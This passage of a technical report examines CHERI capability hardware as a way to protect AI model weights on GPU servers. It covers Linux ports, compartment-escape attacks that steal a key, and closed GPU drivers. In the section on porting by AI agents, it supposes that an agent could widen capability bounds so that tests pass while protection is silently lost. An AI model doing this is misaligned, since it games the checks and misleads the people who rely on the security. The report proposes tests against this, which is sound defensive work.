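| Default capability covers the whole address space | 64 GB | 100% |
| Default capability covers the library's own 2 GB | 2 GB | 3% |
| Default capability also covers the staging buffer | 22 GB | 34% |

A library that copies weights to the GPU would probably fall in the last row. Such a library uses ordinary pointers, so it could not use a separate capability for the staging buffer even if the wrapper supplied one. The default capability covers a single continuous range, so the developers would have to put the buffer next to the library's own memory or give the library access to whatever lay between them. Confinement would then protect users' prompts and any keys kept elsewhere, but not the weights in the buffer.

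The share of code that a company has recompiled is therefore a poor measure of its exposure. Even if the old library made up only 1 per cent of the program's lines, an error in it could reach everything.

### Huawei's Linux port

Bounds can be missing even when every pointer is a capability. In September 2022, Huawei and the German research organisation Fraunhofer published a version of Linux for CHERI RISC-V processors. Kasatkin announced it to other Linux developers in *Linux support for RISC-V CHERI* (2022). Wang, Kasatkin and colleagues believe it was the first successful port of a full Linux system to CHERI hardware (*Cherifying Linux*, 2024).

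In *CHERI Roadmap for Linux*, Randal, Almatary and colleagues in the CHERI Alliance's Linux working group call the port's protection "ineffectual" because the port appears to remake capabilities from integers throughout the kernel and user programs, often without suitable bounds.

One example is `mmap`, the call a program uses to ask the kernel for a region of memory. In CheriBSD, the kernel returns a capability bounded to that region. In Huawei's port, a wrapper inside the program makes the capability and sets its bounds. The program must therefore already hold a capability wide enough to make pointers to any region, and an attacker who controls the program can use it too. If the software remakes a pointer without setting bounds, even a simple overflow succeeds. The pointer is still 128 bits long with a valid tag, so a quick inspection might not reveal the problem.

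Huawei's port was an early prototype. Its critics work for Arm, Google, Codasip, Cambridge and Capabilities Limited, most of which have CHERI projects of their own. The critics also cite legal reasons for not building on the port. But their technical objection is specific and the code is public, so anyone can check it.

Some conversion from integers to capabilities is hard to avoid. Codasip's Linux port does it too, for instance in code that translates between virtual and physical addresses. In *Porting Linux to CHERI*, Shaw (2025) says his team tries to keep the bounds on the resulting capabilities as tight as possible.

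### What a malicious library can reach

Compartments can fail to isolate code even when every pointer has good bounds. Guzairov, Potanin and colleagues (2026) tested this on Morello boards in *A Security Analysis of CheriBSD and Morello Linux*. They assumed that the attacker's code was already running inside one unprivileged library, perhaps through a tampered package. The library could call common functions, such as the memory allocator, but the study excluded attacks through direct system calls.

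Their main tool was a recursive scan. It starts from any capability the library holds, such as its stack pointer, and searches all the memory within its bounds for more valid capabilities. It then searches the memory that those cover, and so on. If the compartment is sound, the scan should never leave it. They found four ways out:

| Attack | How it works | Morello Linux | CheriBSD with compartments and revocation on |
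|---|---|---|---|
| Stack walking | Search the stack for capabilities left by earlier function calls | Works | Blocked |
| Library handle | Call `dlopen`, which loads libraries, and read the internal record it returns | Works | Works |
| Heap scavenging | Allocate memory repeatedly and look for capabilities left by previous owners | Works | Works |
| Heap storing | Keep pointers to freed memory until the main program reuses it | Works | Blocked |

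CheriBSD blocked stack walking by giving each library its own stack, and it blocked heap storing through revocation. Morello Linux had no such built-in protections. One of its example programs keeps a secret behind a sealed capability, but the capability needed to unseal it was still on the stack. The team used that unsealing capability to read the secret.

In their final demonstration, on CheriBSD, the team stole a private encryption key from the main program. The record that `dlopen` returned led to the records of every other loaded library. The scan found 75 capabilities through the threading library alone, including one covering the 2 MB region that held the key. A real attack would probably be harder, because the team had used a debugger to learn roughly where the key was, and the key was stored as text with a recognisable heading.

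A tampered Python package containing C code would put an attacker in much the same position on a GPU host, where the key that decrypts the weights would be an obvious target.

Guzairov and colleagues blame the attacks on the operating systems, linkers and allocators, not the CHERI architecture. None of them forged a capability or exceeded its bounds. The team proposed sealing the `dlopen` handle so that only the linker could open it, and clearing freed memory before reuse.

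The changes CheriBSD (2026) lists for its July release include neither fix. The release does tighten the bounds on executable code and makes a previously optional protection for function pointers permanent in compartmentalised programs. The developers still describe library compartments as "neither complete nor intended to be secure". The PoisonCap prototype from Wang and colleagues clears memory automatically when an allocator reuses it, which should stop heap scavenging.

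The compartments are further along in compatibility. Gao, Baldwin and colleagues report in *Efficient linkage-based compartmentalization on CHERI* that large programs such as Chromium regularly run with more than 500 of them. Of the thousands of programs they tested, only the V8 JavaScript engine needed source changes, totalling fewer than 300 lines. Capabilities Limited planned to prepare library compartments for the main version of FreeBSD between October 2026 and February 2027. In slides from June 2026, Davis put them among the more disruptive changes, with a higher adoption risk.

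### Should hybrid support survive?

Davis calls support for old programs "imperative". Porting Chromium to basic working order took about 18 person-months, and a company can't stop its servers during a port of that size. It could recompile the kernel first, then the programs that handle untrusted input. *Two Stories for "What is CHERI?"* also argues for using confined old code as a lightweight process within a process, which could share data with its neighbours through capabilities instead of slow messages. The post concedes that this gives weaker isolation than separate processes, and that hybrid mode is out of fashion among CHERI developers.

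Randal and colleagues hope that Linux can eventually do without a hybrid kernel. A hybrid kernel requires developers to mark the pointers in system-call arguments and translate between two conventions, which is disruptive and adds maintenance work. Anderson's *Capabilities Great and Small* says that purecap code is the priority for the main version of LLVM, the compiler project CHERI depends on. Hybrid support remains in a separate version for now. The FreeBSD work also concentrates on purecap code, which Davis considers the most secure option and the least disruptive to the source code.

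These positions are closer than they look, because the Linux roadmap opposes mixing two kinds of pointer inside the kernel but still includes running old 64-bit programs as separate processes on a capability kernel. A company with an old program can expect support, but one that uses an old library inside a new program may have to maintain much of that combination itself. For a GPU host, moving the closed library into its own process may be more practical, even though the two processes must then share the staging buffer and pass messages.

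### Testing a claim that a host "has CHERI"

A vendor could truthfully say that a host "has CHERI" in any of these mixtures. After the British defence trial, Faily warned of a "market for lemons", in which buyers cannot tell good security from bad. A buyer who wants to protect weights should ask the vendor to name the components from which an attacker cannot reach the unencrypted weights or their keys. The buyer can then check the claim in five steps, using the configuration that the vendor ships:

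1. List everything that runs in integer mode, including kernel modules, with the range of each default capability. If a range includes the weights or a key, the claim fails for that component.
2. Request a 4,096-byte buffer from the allocator, from `mmap` and from the GPU driver, and try to write at byte 4,096 of each. Every attempt should cause an exception. Then search the kernel and programs for capabilities much wider than the objects they point to, which is where Huawei's port would probably fail.
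3. Check whether revocation covers the kernel as well as user programs, and whether the allocators clear memory before reuse.
4. Run the recursive scan from inside the least trusted library. It should find no route to the weights or keys.
5. Check the compiler settings and confirm that compartments are switched on. In the 2025 version of CheriBSD, for example, CheriBSD (2025) explains that administrators have to change a setting to turn on library compartments for the whole system.

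Part of this work already exists. CheriBSD's test suite checks the bounds that programs receive when they start and the handling of system-call arguments, and the Linux roadmap proposes adapting the suite.

A host can fail the first step for one component and still be worth buying. For example, a vendor might say that the kernel and GPU driver are purecap, but that one closed library runs in integer mode with access to 22 GB, including the staging buffer. That is a weaker claim than "has CHERI" seems to imply, but the buyer would know which library to watch and could decide whether to move it into a separate process.

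## Linux on capability hardware

GPU servers run Linux, but the most mature operating system for CHERI is CheriBSD. In their Linux roadmap, Randal and colleagues call the Linux work so far less comprehensive and aim for feature parity with CheriBSD. Researchers still tend to build for CheriBSD first. For example, *TechReport* (2026) describes a CHERI version of the gem5 processor simulator that boots a CheriBSD kernel.

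Most applications need little more than recompiling, but a kernel does things with pointers that applications seldom do. *CHERI Linux* (Shaw, 2025) reports that in April 2025 Codasip's port, then based on Linux 6.10, touched 4,133 files, added 115,253 lines and removed 17,312. Linux has roughly 40 million lines, so the additions come to about 0.3 per cent, some ten times the rate for the KDE desktop. Since Codasip removed so few lines, at least about 85 per cent of the additions must be new code rather than edits to existing lines.

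### Pointers stored as integers

Kernel code often keeps an address in a variable of type `unsigned long`, which is as long as a pointer on today's 64-bit processors. On CHERI it is only half as long. The following lines round a pointer `p` down to a multiple of 16 in two ways:

```c
unsigned long a = (unsigned long)p;
char *q = (char *)(a & ~15UL);

uintptr_t b = (uintptr_t)p;
char *r = (char *)(b & ~15UL);
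```

On an ordinary processor, `q` and `r` are the same. On CHERI, `a` receives only the address, so `q` has no valid tag and any access through it causes an exception. `b` holds the whole capability. As Anderson explains, the compiler extracts the address, does the arithmetic, and puts the result back into the original capability, so `r` works as long as it is still within the bounds of `p`. CTSRD-CHERI's *CHERI C/C++ Programming Guide* gives the general rule that a program can use a pointer that has passed through an integer only if the integer's type was `uintptr_t` or `intptr_t`.

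The kernel stores pointers in `unsigned long` throughout its code, and developers have to find where the value is a pointer and not just an address. Longer integer types would cause other problems. When the Arm engineer Kevin Brodsky documented Arm's choices in January 2023, the kernel developer Arnd Bergmann replied that a 128-bit `long long` would also cause trouble in the kernel and that there was "clearly no good solution here."

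### Structures that change size

```c
struct request {
    int   length;
    void *data;
};
```

A structure that holds a length followed by a pointer takes up 16 bytes on an ordinary 64-bit processor: four for the length, four of padding and eight for the pointer. With capabilities it takes 32, because the pointer needs 16 bytes and must start at a multiple of 16. Code that assumes the old size will read the wrong bytes.

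The problem is worse when a program and the kernel share a structure. Lant found one such bug in Arm's Linux for Morello (Lant and Leaf, 2024). He was running the test script for WireGuard, a virtual private network, when some commands to the iptables firewall failed because the program and the kernel used different sizes for the same record. His fix added one line to a header file. It was his first patch to the kernel, so the hard part of such bugs is mostly finding them.

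Some system calls pass the kernel a pointer that it only stores and later returns. For instance, servers use epoll to wait for network traffic, and a program can attach any value to a connection and get it back when data arrives. Arm's *LPC2020 Morello cap ABI* (2020) lists this among the places where pointers cross into the kernel. The value is usually a pointer, so the kernel has to store all 128 bits and the tag.

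Tags also cause problems for code that handles whole pages. Linux can save memory by merging pages with identical contents, but on a CHERI machine two pages can contain the same bytes and different tags. Brodsky therefore disabled merging for Morello and made the page comparison always report a difference.

### Copying to and from a program's memory

The kernel uses a small set of functions, such as `copy_from_user`, to read and write a program's memory. Arm's port at first took the address from the program's capability and ignored the bounds. In October 2023 Brodsky changed these functions to use the capability itself, so a copy that exceeds the bounds fails with an error.

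The change broke `strnlen_user`, which measures a string by reading eight bytes at a time. If a program passes a six-byte string that starts at a multiple of eight, the kernel reads two bytes past the end. This is harmless on an ordinary processor, because an aligned group of eight bytes never crosses into another page. But the capability may cover exactly six bytes, and then the read fails. Brodsky's new version checks the bounds and reads the ends of the string byte by byte. He wrote that the patch was "a lot more complex than I expected". The stricter checks also exposed a wrong message size in one of the project's own tests and various faults in the Linux Test Project, the standard kernel test suite.

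### eBPF and loadable modules

With eBPF, an administrator can load small programs into a running kernel, for example to filter network packets. The kernel first runs a verifier to check that the program is safe, then usually compiles the program to machine code. According to Leaf, who works at Arm, mistakes in the verifier have repeatedly let attackers read and write any kernel memory, because nothing checks the program once it is running.

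Leaf proposed a compartment that uses Morello's default data capability. The kernel gives the eBPF program its own stack, narrows the range that its ordinary pointers can reach, and enters it through a sealed function pointer. A program that tricked the verifier would then cause an exception if it accessed memory outside that range. Leaf's draft worked, but the range was still very wide, and programs could not call the kernel's helper functions. Helpers are hard to support because some accept any pointer as an argument, so a confined program could use one to read memory that it cannot read itself.

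Codasip had basic eBPF working in its kernel by August 2025. Edge reported that the compiler that produces eBPF programs still did not support capabilities. The developers had not decided how to support existing eBPF binaries.

Loadable modules are pieces of the kernel, often drivers, that Linux adds while it is running. A module's source may contain a line such as `void (*callback)(void) = handler;`, which stores the address of a function. An ordinary loader fills in that address as a number, but a CHERI loader has to make a capability with suitable bounds and permissions, because a file cannot contain a valid tag. Modules must also be compiled with 128-bit pointers, which is a particular problem for drivers with closed-source parts. Codasip's kernel could not load modules in April 2025.

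### One system call under PCuABI

Arm's pure-capability kernel-user ABI, or PCuABI, sets the rules for calls between a program and the kernel when every pointer that passes between them is a capability. Suppose a program asks for 20,000 bytes:

```c
char *p = mmap(NULL, 20000, PROT_READ | PROT_WRITE,
               MAP_PRIVATE | MAP_ANONYMOUS, -1, 0);
```

On ordinary Linux, the kernel finds free addresses and returns a 64-bit number. Brodsky and his colleague Amit Kachhap added these steps for PCuABI:

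1. The kernel rounds the request up to five pages, or 20,480 bytes, and records a reservation, which consists of a start address, a length and permissions.
2. It aligns the reservation so that a capability can express the bounds exactly. No unrelated mapping can use the padding, so a pointer to a very large buffer cannot reach its neighbours.
3. It builds a capability with the reservation's bounds and with permissions based on the request. It also sets a software-defined permission that marks the holder as the owner of the memory.
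4. It returns this capability as `p`.

Writing to `p[20480]` now causes an exception. The program can pass a library a copy of `p` that lacks the owner's permission, so the library can use the memory but cannot release it. If the library calls `munmap` with a plain address, the kernel returns an error, whereas ordinary Linux would release the memory. The library also cannot map something else over the buffer by giving only its address.

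The rules also protect the program from mistakes the kernel makes on its behalf. If an attacker corrupts a length so that the program tries to send 30,000 bytes from `p` to the network, an ordinary kernel will also send whatever readable data follows the buffer. Under PCuABI the kernel cannot copy anything past byte 20,479. This would block a common way of leaking data from an inference server, but it does not protect against errors in the kernel's own pointers if the kernel is hybrid.

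Metzger and Davis (2026), in *Portable CHERI OS APIs*, note that CheriBSD reports a capability violation with a dedicated signal, while Linux uses the same signal as for ordinary invalid accesses. On Linux, a monitoring tool that looks only at the signal therefore can't tell a blocked attack from a common crash. Linux also lacks some of CheriBSD's `mmap` options. Software written for one system may need changes for the other, and Metzger and Davis want the two to converge.

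### From Arm's kernel to Codasip's

Arm began with a hybrid kernel to limit the work. Linux already uses the label `__user` to mark pointers that come from programs, and Arm redefined the label so that the compiler treats those pointers as capabilities. Brodsky wrote that converting the kernel's own pointers would be "a major undertaking", mainly because so many are stored as `long`. Frascino (2022), also of Arm, told Bergmann in September 2022 that the work had started almost two years earlier.

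Codasip started from Arm's code and then made every kernel pointer a capability:

| Date | Linux version | State of the port |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 6.10 | Two thirds of the standard tests pass; modules, eBPF and virtual machines switched off |
| August 2025 | 6.16 | Networking, USB, PCIe and basic eBPF work; some tests still fail |
| December 2025 | 6.16 | Public code boots in an emulator |
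| January 2026 | 6.18 | Some unmodified programs run beside protected ones |

The port now follows new Linux releases more closely. In April 2025 it was based on a version about nine months old, but Codasip had Linux 6.16 running within weeks of its release. The Capable Hub's *Linux* (2026) lists a version from 26 January based on Linux 6.18, released on 30 November. Arm's Morello branch was still based on 6.7, released in January 2024.

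The public software was still new in December, when The Capable Hub, a British non-profit that works on open-source CHERI software, compiled the kernel and started it in the QEMU emulator. Its *Getting started with CHERI Linux on RISC-V* describes how the kernel printed its root capability, reported a pure-capability interface for programs, and then stopped because there were no programs for it to run. Codasip had only just published the C library that programs needed.

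Other groups have since used the port. Woodruff (2026) reports in *CVA6 CHERI Performance* that Capabilities Limited got Linux running on its CVA6 core with the draft RISC-V standard. In *Poster highlights*, Eftimakis (2025) describes work at Cambridge that runs memory-safe Linux and CheriBSD virtual machines side by side on seL4, the formally verified kernel.

### What a server still lacks

A small Linux system needs far fewer parts than a GPU host. Randal and colleagues list the state of each part in the roadmap, which they update as work proceeds:

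| Part | State in the roadmap | Use on a GPU host |
|---|---|---|
| glibc, the standard C library | Early versions for Morello and RISC-V | Most server software depends on it |
| UEFI, the firmware that starts servers | No work on capability support | Runs before the kernel |
| KVM, for virtual machines | Early on Morello, and only for ordinary guests; not considered for RISC-V | Separates customers and projects |
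| Containers | Need a CHERI version of the Go language | Start most AI programs |
| RDMA, direct memory access between servers | Effect on tags not analysed | Carries training traffic |
| Revocation for user programs | No feasibility study | Stops use after reallocation |
| Server distribution | A research topic | Supplies tested packages and updates |

Some of these gaps are smaller than they look. Morello boards already start from UEFI firmware, so an operator could probably boot a CHERI server the same way and leave the firmware without CHERI protection at first. Model weights can travel over RDMA without tags and lose nothing, because they contain no pointers. But if the hardware lets a network card overwrite a capability without clearing its tag, a remote machine could forge pointers.

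Revocation is a more serious problem, because the Utah study suggested that a capability kernel without it would still have most of the flaws useful for stealing model weights. Linux needs new memory management code even to revoke pointers in user programs. Randal and colleagues expect CheriBSD developers to attempt revocation for the kernel heap first, and Linux developers to copy the result.

LLVM can produce protected code but cannot yet run as a protected program, another gap that particularly affects AI software. Randal and colleagues think this blocks much of the software that uses LLVM to compile code at run time. XLA and Triton, two compilers that AI programs commonly use, are built on LLVM. A company could run them as ordinary processes, but they would then have no protection from their own errors.

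### Upstreaming, and who pays for it

Until CHERI support is accepted into the main version of Linux, a step called upstreaming, somebody has to reapply thousands of changes to each new release, and security fixes may arrive late.

LLVM was the first to start adding CHERI support to its main version. Anderson reported in April 2026 that it had accepted capability types, some linker support and the definitions of RISC-V's capability registers, but not yet the basic CHERI instructions, so the standard compiler could not build a CHERI kernel. Developers also have to change optimisations that are correct on every other processor. For example, a compiler may replace several one-byte reads with a single four-byte read, which fails on CHERI if the last byte is out of bounds. The draft RISC-V standard is incompatible with the encoding in Codasip's X730, so programs for that core will need recompiling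 for chips that follow the standard.

Many Linux distributions depend on GCC. Arm made a prototype version for Morello that can compile glibc, but Randal and colleagues could not tell who would maintain it.

**Rust** has two independent CHERI compilers for Morello. Rust, like the Linux kernel, has tended to treat pointers and addresses as the same size. CHERIoT's *status update* (2026) describes separating the two sizes in the compiler and getting Rust's basic libraries to build for CHERI microcontrollers. Servers need the same change for 64-bit processors.

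Work to merge CHERI support into the mainline Linux kernel has hardly begun. The Capable Hub (2026) said in March that it had started to send patches upstream and called them trivial. Randal and colleagues say that engaging the Linux community will require widely available CHERI hardware, but chipmakers are in turn waiting for software. FreeBSD is much further along and, unlike Linux, has a target date. According to the CHERI Alliance's *New InnovateUK-funded project to merge CHERI support into FreeBSD*, the project aims to have the mature parts of CheriBSD in FreeBSD 16.0, due in December 2027.

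The British government and a few companies provide most of the money for Linux on CHERI. UKRI funds the Capable Hub, whose directors come from Codasip and two engineering firms, The Good Penguin and BayLibre. In March 2026 the Capable Hub was expanding to a team of eight engineers. It also runs shared test machines, including Morello boards. Codasip pays for its own kernel team, and Arm paid for much of the Morello work. If an engineer costs $400,000 a year, doubling the Capable Hub's team would cost about $3.2 million a year, or 4 per cent of what GPT-4 reportedly cost to train. An AI company that wanted CHERI hosts could easily afford this and could start without waiting for a chip.

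### Porting by AI agents

Edge reports that in 2025 Shaw doubted that AI could reliably translate every C program into Rust. Porting C to CHERI should be easier because the code stays in C and most lines don't change. The compiler catches many mistakes, and the Linux Test Project catches others. Current AI agents handle this kind of work well, although the Capable Hub's account of its progress in March 2026 mentions only human engineers and automated tests.

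When a conversion from an integer breaks a pointer, an agent may choose the quickest repair, which is to make a new capability with very wide bounds. The program then runs and passes every functional test, but the protection is gone, much as the roadmap describes in Huawei's port. An agent therefore needs tests that try to exceed the bounds of each object. Adapting CheriBSD's test suite to Linux would be a good first task for an agent.

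A fair trial would have an agent and an engineer who knows CHERI separately port the same kernel subsystem, one that nobody has ported before. Reviewers could compare the hours spent, tests passed, and number of capabilities wider than the objects they point to.

### Compartments for kernel modules

Once its kernel modules load, Codasip wants to put each one in a compartment, so that a flaw in a network driver, say, would not expose the whole kernel. Shaw told the Linux Security Summit in August 2025 that this was difficult because modules need a lot of access to the main kernel. Elena Reshetova, one of the organisers, asked whether compartments made sense for Linux, since the kernel was not designed with them in mind. Shaw agreed that the work would be "very challenging" but thought it "at least to some extent achievable", pointing to McKee and colleagues' work on compartments with other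 hardware.

Reshetova's doubt is well founded for drivers that exchange complicated structures with the kernel. Each function that a module can call needs a check on its arguments, and Leaf's unsolved problem with eBPF helpers is a smaller case of this problem. Some evidence supports Shaw, however. Randal and colleagues describe a prototype that isolates simple kernel modules on small processors without page tables, and CheriBSD has an early prototype on Morello.

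To protect weights, developers could focus on confining modules that receive untrusted data and have no reason to touch weights, such as drivers for network cards and USB devices. Confining the GPU driver would do little to protect the weights, because the driver has to handle the buffers that contain them. If Codasip could confine one real network driver at full speed, with no capability that leads to the page cache, that would answer most of Reshetova's objection for modules of this kind.

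### The milestone for Linux

The clearest early sign of progress would be a smaller patch to the main Linux kernel. Codasip's port changed 4,133 files in 2025, and that number should fall towards zero as the main kernel accepts the changes. If it grows, CHERI Linux will probably remain a separate version that a few engineers maintain.

Linux will be ready for GPU hosts when a major distribution ships a server image whose capability kernel is built from mainline Linux without private patches. The image should boot on a CHERI server, load a GPU driver as a module, and run a containerised inference server for a month with revocation switched on. It should pass as many Linux Test Project tests as the ordinary image of the same release, as well as a suite of tests for out-of-bounds access to kernel and user buffers.

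## Closed GPU drivers and libraries

A server image for GPU hosts also needs a GPU driver and the libraries that inference servers call. NVIDIA releases most of these libraries for its GPUs only as compiled binaries, but a compiler needs source code to turn pointers into capabilities. In a binary, a pointer looks like any other 64-bit number, and the binary doesn't reliably record the size of the object that the pointer refers to, so an automatic conversion tool would have to guess the bounds. Whoever holds a layer's source code therefore decides whether that layer gets full protection.

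### NVIDIA's stack, from the kernel up

In May 2022 NVIDIA published the source of its Linux kernel modules under both the GPL and the MIT licence, starting with data-centre GPUs. Most of the rest of its GPU software is still closed. *Reverse Engineering the CUDA Software Stack* (Stapleton, 2026) lists the compiler, the driver library and the maths libraries as proprietary. The sizes below are approximate, refer to compiled files, and change with each release.

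| Layer | Size | Source | Who could recompile it | Access to weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel modules | 6 MB for the core file | Open | Anyone | Host memory, and GPU memory through the GPU |
| Firmware on the GPU's own processor | Tens of MB | Closed | NVIDIA | GPU memory |
| Driver library (libcuda) | Tens of MB | Closed | NVIDIA | All memory of the program that loads it |
| CUDA runtime | Under 1 MB | Closed | NVIDIA | Same |
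| Compiler | Tens of MB | Mostly closed, built on LLVM | NVIDIA | None on a build machine |
| Maths libraries (cuBLAS, cuDNN) | Hundreds of MB | Closed | NVIDIA | All memory of the program that loads them |
| Communication library (NCCL) | Smaller | Open | Anyone | Same, plus traffic between GPUs |

The only closed code that would need recompiling for a CHERI host is the driver library, the runtime and the host-side parts of the maths libraries. The firmware runs on the GPU, and the maths libraries are mostly GPU machine code, which the host processor never executes.

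The kernel part of NVIDIA's driver has also shrunk. The technical blog threedots.ovh measured the core file of the older closed module at 44 MB and that of the open one at 6.3 MB. Much of the difference probably comes from GPU management code that now runs as firmware and from firmware for older chips in the closed file. This leaves less code to port, but it moves some of the work into closed firmware that can read GPU memory.

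Anyone could start porting the open modules to a capability kernel today, but NVIDIA requires the modules and the closed libraries to come from the same release, so an outsider would have to repeat part of the work for each release. New releases often add support for new hardware. CUDA 13.5, for example, added full support for the Vera Rubin generation in November (NVIDIA, 2026).

A ported kernel driver would be useful even if the libraries stayed closed, because the libraries could run in an ordinary 64-bit process on a capability kernel. Linux runs 32-bit programs on 64-bit kernels in a similar way, using driver code that translates the 32-bit data structures. Capabilities would still not protect the libraries from their own errors.

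### AMD, Google and the open NVIDIA drivers

| Stack | Kernel driver | Host libraries | Who could build a capability version |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA CUDA | Open, but outside mainline Linux | Mostly closed | NVIDIA |
| AMD ROCm | Open, in mainline Linux | Open | Anyone |
| Google TPU | Linux's general VFIO interface on newer chips | Compiler (XLA) open, driver library (libtpu) closed | Google |
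| Nouveau and Nova, for NVIDIA GPUs | Open, in mainline Linux | Open, but without CUDA | Anyone |

In licensing terms, AMD's stack is the easiest to port. A university or an AI company could recompile ROCm without asking AMD, although the GPU's firmware would remain closed. The kernel driver is the hard part because it is so large. *Deprivileging Low-Level GPU Drivers Efficiently with User-Space Processes and CHERI Compartments* (Metzger, Markettos and colleagues, 2025) mentions a Linux GPU driver of more than three million lines, a size that fits AMD's. Much of the extra code in drivers this large is register definitions, which contain no pointers.

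Google has the source code for every layer of its TPU software and operates most of the servers that run it, so it could move its own hosts to CHERI without persuading any outside customer.

Nouveau is an older driver that volunteers wrote by reverse engineering NVIDIA's chips. Nova is its successor for newer GPUs, written in Rust with help from NVIDIA. 快科技's *开源GPU驱动再进一步！英伟达Nova大幅更新* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that Nova received code for the Hopper and Blackwell generations in August. Ježek's *Ovladač Nvidia Nova s novinkami pro jádro Linux 7.3* describes the same updates for Linux 7.3. Maldonado's *NVIDIA sube su vGPU a Nova* (2026) reports that part of Nova's support for sharing a GPU among virtual machines goes into Linux 7.5, and the rest will not arrive before 7.6.

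Nova alone will not make CUDA open source. The kernel's maintainers accept a GPU driver only if an open library uses it, as Collabora (2019) explained when its developers submitted Panfrost, the driver for Arm's Mali GPUs. Graphics code can meet this rule because Mesa, the open graphics library, includes NVK, a driver for NVIDIA's GPUs. *Open-source Vulkan driver NVK gains experimental DLSS support* (James, 2026) reports that NVK still uses closed code for NVIDIA's image-upscaling feature, which it runs by importing prebuilt CUDA binaries. Those binaries run on the GPU, so they would not be an obstacle to a CHERI host.

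### What recompiling would not fix

Some code needs changes by hand even when the source is available. The kernel and a GPU library communicate mostly through `ioctl`, a system call that passes a request number and the address of a structure. By convention, Linux drivers store pointers in these structures as 64-bit integers. Panfrost's structure for submitting work begins like this:

```c
struct drm_panfrost_submit {
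    __u64 jc;             /* address of the job on the GPU */
    __u64 in_syncs;       /* address of an array in the program */
    __u32 in_sync_count;
    /* ... */
};
```

The fields `jc` and `in_syncs` both hold addresses and have the same type. The GPU uses the address in `jc`, so that field can stay an integer. The kernel uses `in_syncs` to read the program's memory, so on a pure-capability system it must become a capability, which changes the structure's layout for both the kernel and the library. A compiler cannot determine from the types which field must change, so a person or an AI agent has to check how the driver uses each one.

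CUDA's unified memory can give the CPU and the GPU the same address for a buffer and move its pages between them as needed. This works for weights, which contain no pointers, but fails for a linked list, because GPU code uses 8-byte pointers and CHERI pointers are 16 bytes. The GPU on the Morello board clears the tag of any capability it overwrites, which stops it from forging pointers but also means the CPU cannot use a pointer the GPU has written. A separate GPU with its own memory cannot store tags, so the kernel would have to save them before moving a page there and restore them when the page moves back.

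Programs also generate code while they run. CUDA's driver library contains a compiler that turns a portable form of GPU code into machine code for the installed chip. That machine code runs on the GPU and needs no change, but the compiler runs on the host alongside the weights. Tools that generate host code, such as some machine-learning compilers, would have to produce capability instructions, and the program would need a capability that allows it to execute them.

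Porting hand-written assembly is more tedious than difficult. A routine that reads through the 64-bit register `x0` on an Arm processor must use the capability register `c0` on Morello. Fast copying routines need more care because many move 16 bytes at a time through vector registers, which carry no tags on Morello. These routines copy weights correctly but invalidate any pointers they move.

### Moving a GPU driver out of the kernel

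Even a fully recompiled driver has more power than it needs if it runs in the kernel. CAPcelerate, a £1.2 million Cambridge project funded by Digital Security by Design, examined how capabilities could address this. *CAPcelerate*, a 2022 poster by Markettos, Metzger and colleagues, describes GPU drivers as the largest driver codebases in existence. The team tried its approach on an ordinary Arm board in February 2022, moved to Morello later that year, and published full results in October 2025.

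Metzger and colleagues assumed that capabilities had already stopped most memory errors and that attackers had turned to tampering with the driver's source. On FreeBSD, a tampered driver can give any program administrator privileges by following two pointers from the calling thread and setting a user ID to zero. The hardware would allow this because both pointers are valid.

The team therefore moved most of CheriBSD's Panfrost driver into a separate program:

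1. An application calls Mesa as usual. A small added library catches the requests meant for the kernel driver and sends them to the driver process.
2. The driver process prepares the work and passes it to a scheduler in the kernel. Large buffers do not go through these messages, because the application maps them directly.
3. A small kernel component, which the operating system's vendor would check, edits the GPU's page tables. It creates entries only for memory set aside for GPU buffers, so a hijacked driver cannot give the GPU access to the rest of host memory.
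4. The driver holds a capability to most of the GPU's control registers. Its bounds end before the registers that control the page tables.
5. A short program in an eBPF sandbox acknowledges each interrupt, and the driver process does the rest.

In one version, the driver has its own address space, like any other process. In the other, it shares an address space with the applications, and capabilities keep them apart. The table gives the extra running time for each version compared with running the driver in the kernel.

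| Test | Separate address space | Capability compartment |
|---|---|---|
| Compute programs, average | 7.9% | 6% |
| Compute programs, worst | 48.2% | 36.6% |
| Graphics programs, average | 5.5% | 5% |
| Graphics programs, worst | 12.6% | 11.2% |

Capabilities made less difference to speed than the title might suggest. Most of the isolation comes from moving the driver out of the kernel, which would also work on Intel and AMD processors. CHERI adds checks inside the driver and finer control over the registers.

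The slowdown depends on how often a program sends work to the GPU. In a simplified model, the detour adds the same delay to each submission. If that delay were 50 microseconds, an assumed figure, a 20-millisecond inference step would take 0.25 per cent longer with one submission and 25 per cent longer with 100. The increase with 100 submissions could be smaller if the GPU was still busy with earlier work during the delays.

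Newer GPUs may avoid most of this. Some have a scheduler in firmware, so software outside the kernel can submit work by writing to a register. Sensitive registers may still share a page with that one, a problem Doku and colleagues dealt with for an ordinary Intel network card on Morello. Their kernel component maps all the card's registers but hands out capabilities only to the ranges that a written policy allows. Round trips for small network messages were up to 46 per cent faster than through the kernel. A GPU library could receive a capability to its submission register in the same way, but somebody would have to recompile the library to use it.

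The driver experiment has several limits. Morello's GPU is a mobile chip that shares the CPU's memory. The team tested on one processor core, with a version of CheriBSD that had no revocation for these processes. They also proposed a new register to stop speculative attacks between compartments, but could only imitate its overhead. The prototype increased the amount of kernel code, replacing Panfrost's 3,209 lines there with 4,511. Of these, 822 are specific to the GPU. Any reduction in kernel code would come with larger drivers, which could share the other 3,689 lines.

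The design protects the kernel from the driver, but an attacker who controlled the driver process could probably read a model's weights, because that process handles every application's work and can still ask the kernel to map GPU buffers.

Missing source and unported code also limited the project. The compartment version needs applications in which every pointer is a capability, so the team could not use precompiled Arm binaries. The games' many dependencies had no available capability versions, so the team recorded the games' graphics commands on an Intel laptop and replayed them on Morello.

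### Four ways forward

| Approach | Who has to act | What would stay exposed |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor recompiles its libraries | NVIDIA | Driver use-after-free errors until kernel revocation exists; firmware |
| An open stack replaces the closed one | AMD users, or developers who can replace CUDA | The same, plus mistakes in younger code |
| The closed library runs in a bounded compartment | The server's operator | Everything within the library's bounds, including staging buffers |
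| The driver and libraries run in a separate virtual machine | The server's operator | Everything in that machine, including the weights |

Customers would get the best protection for the least work if GPU vendors recompiled their drivers and libraries for CHERI, because PyTorch and inference servers could keep calling the same functions.

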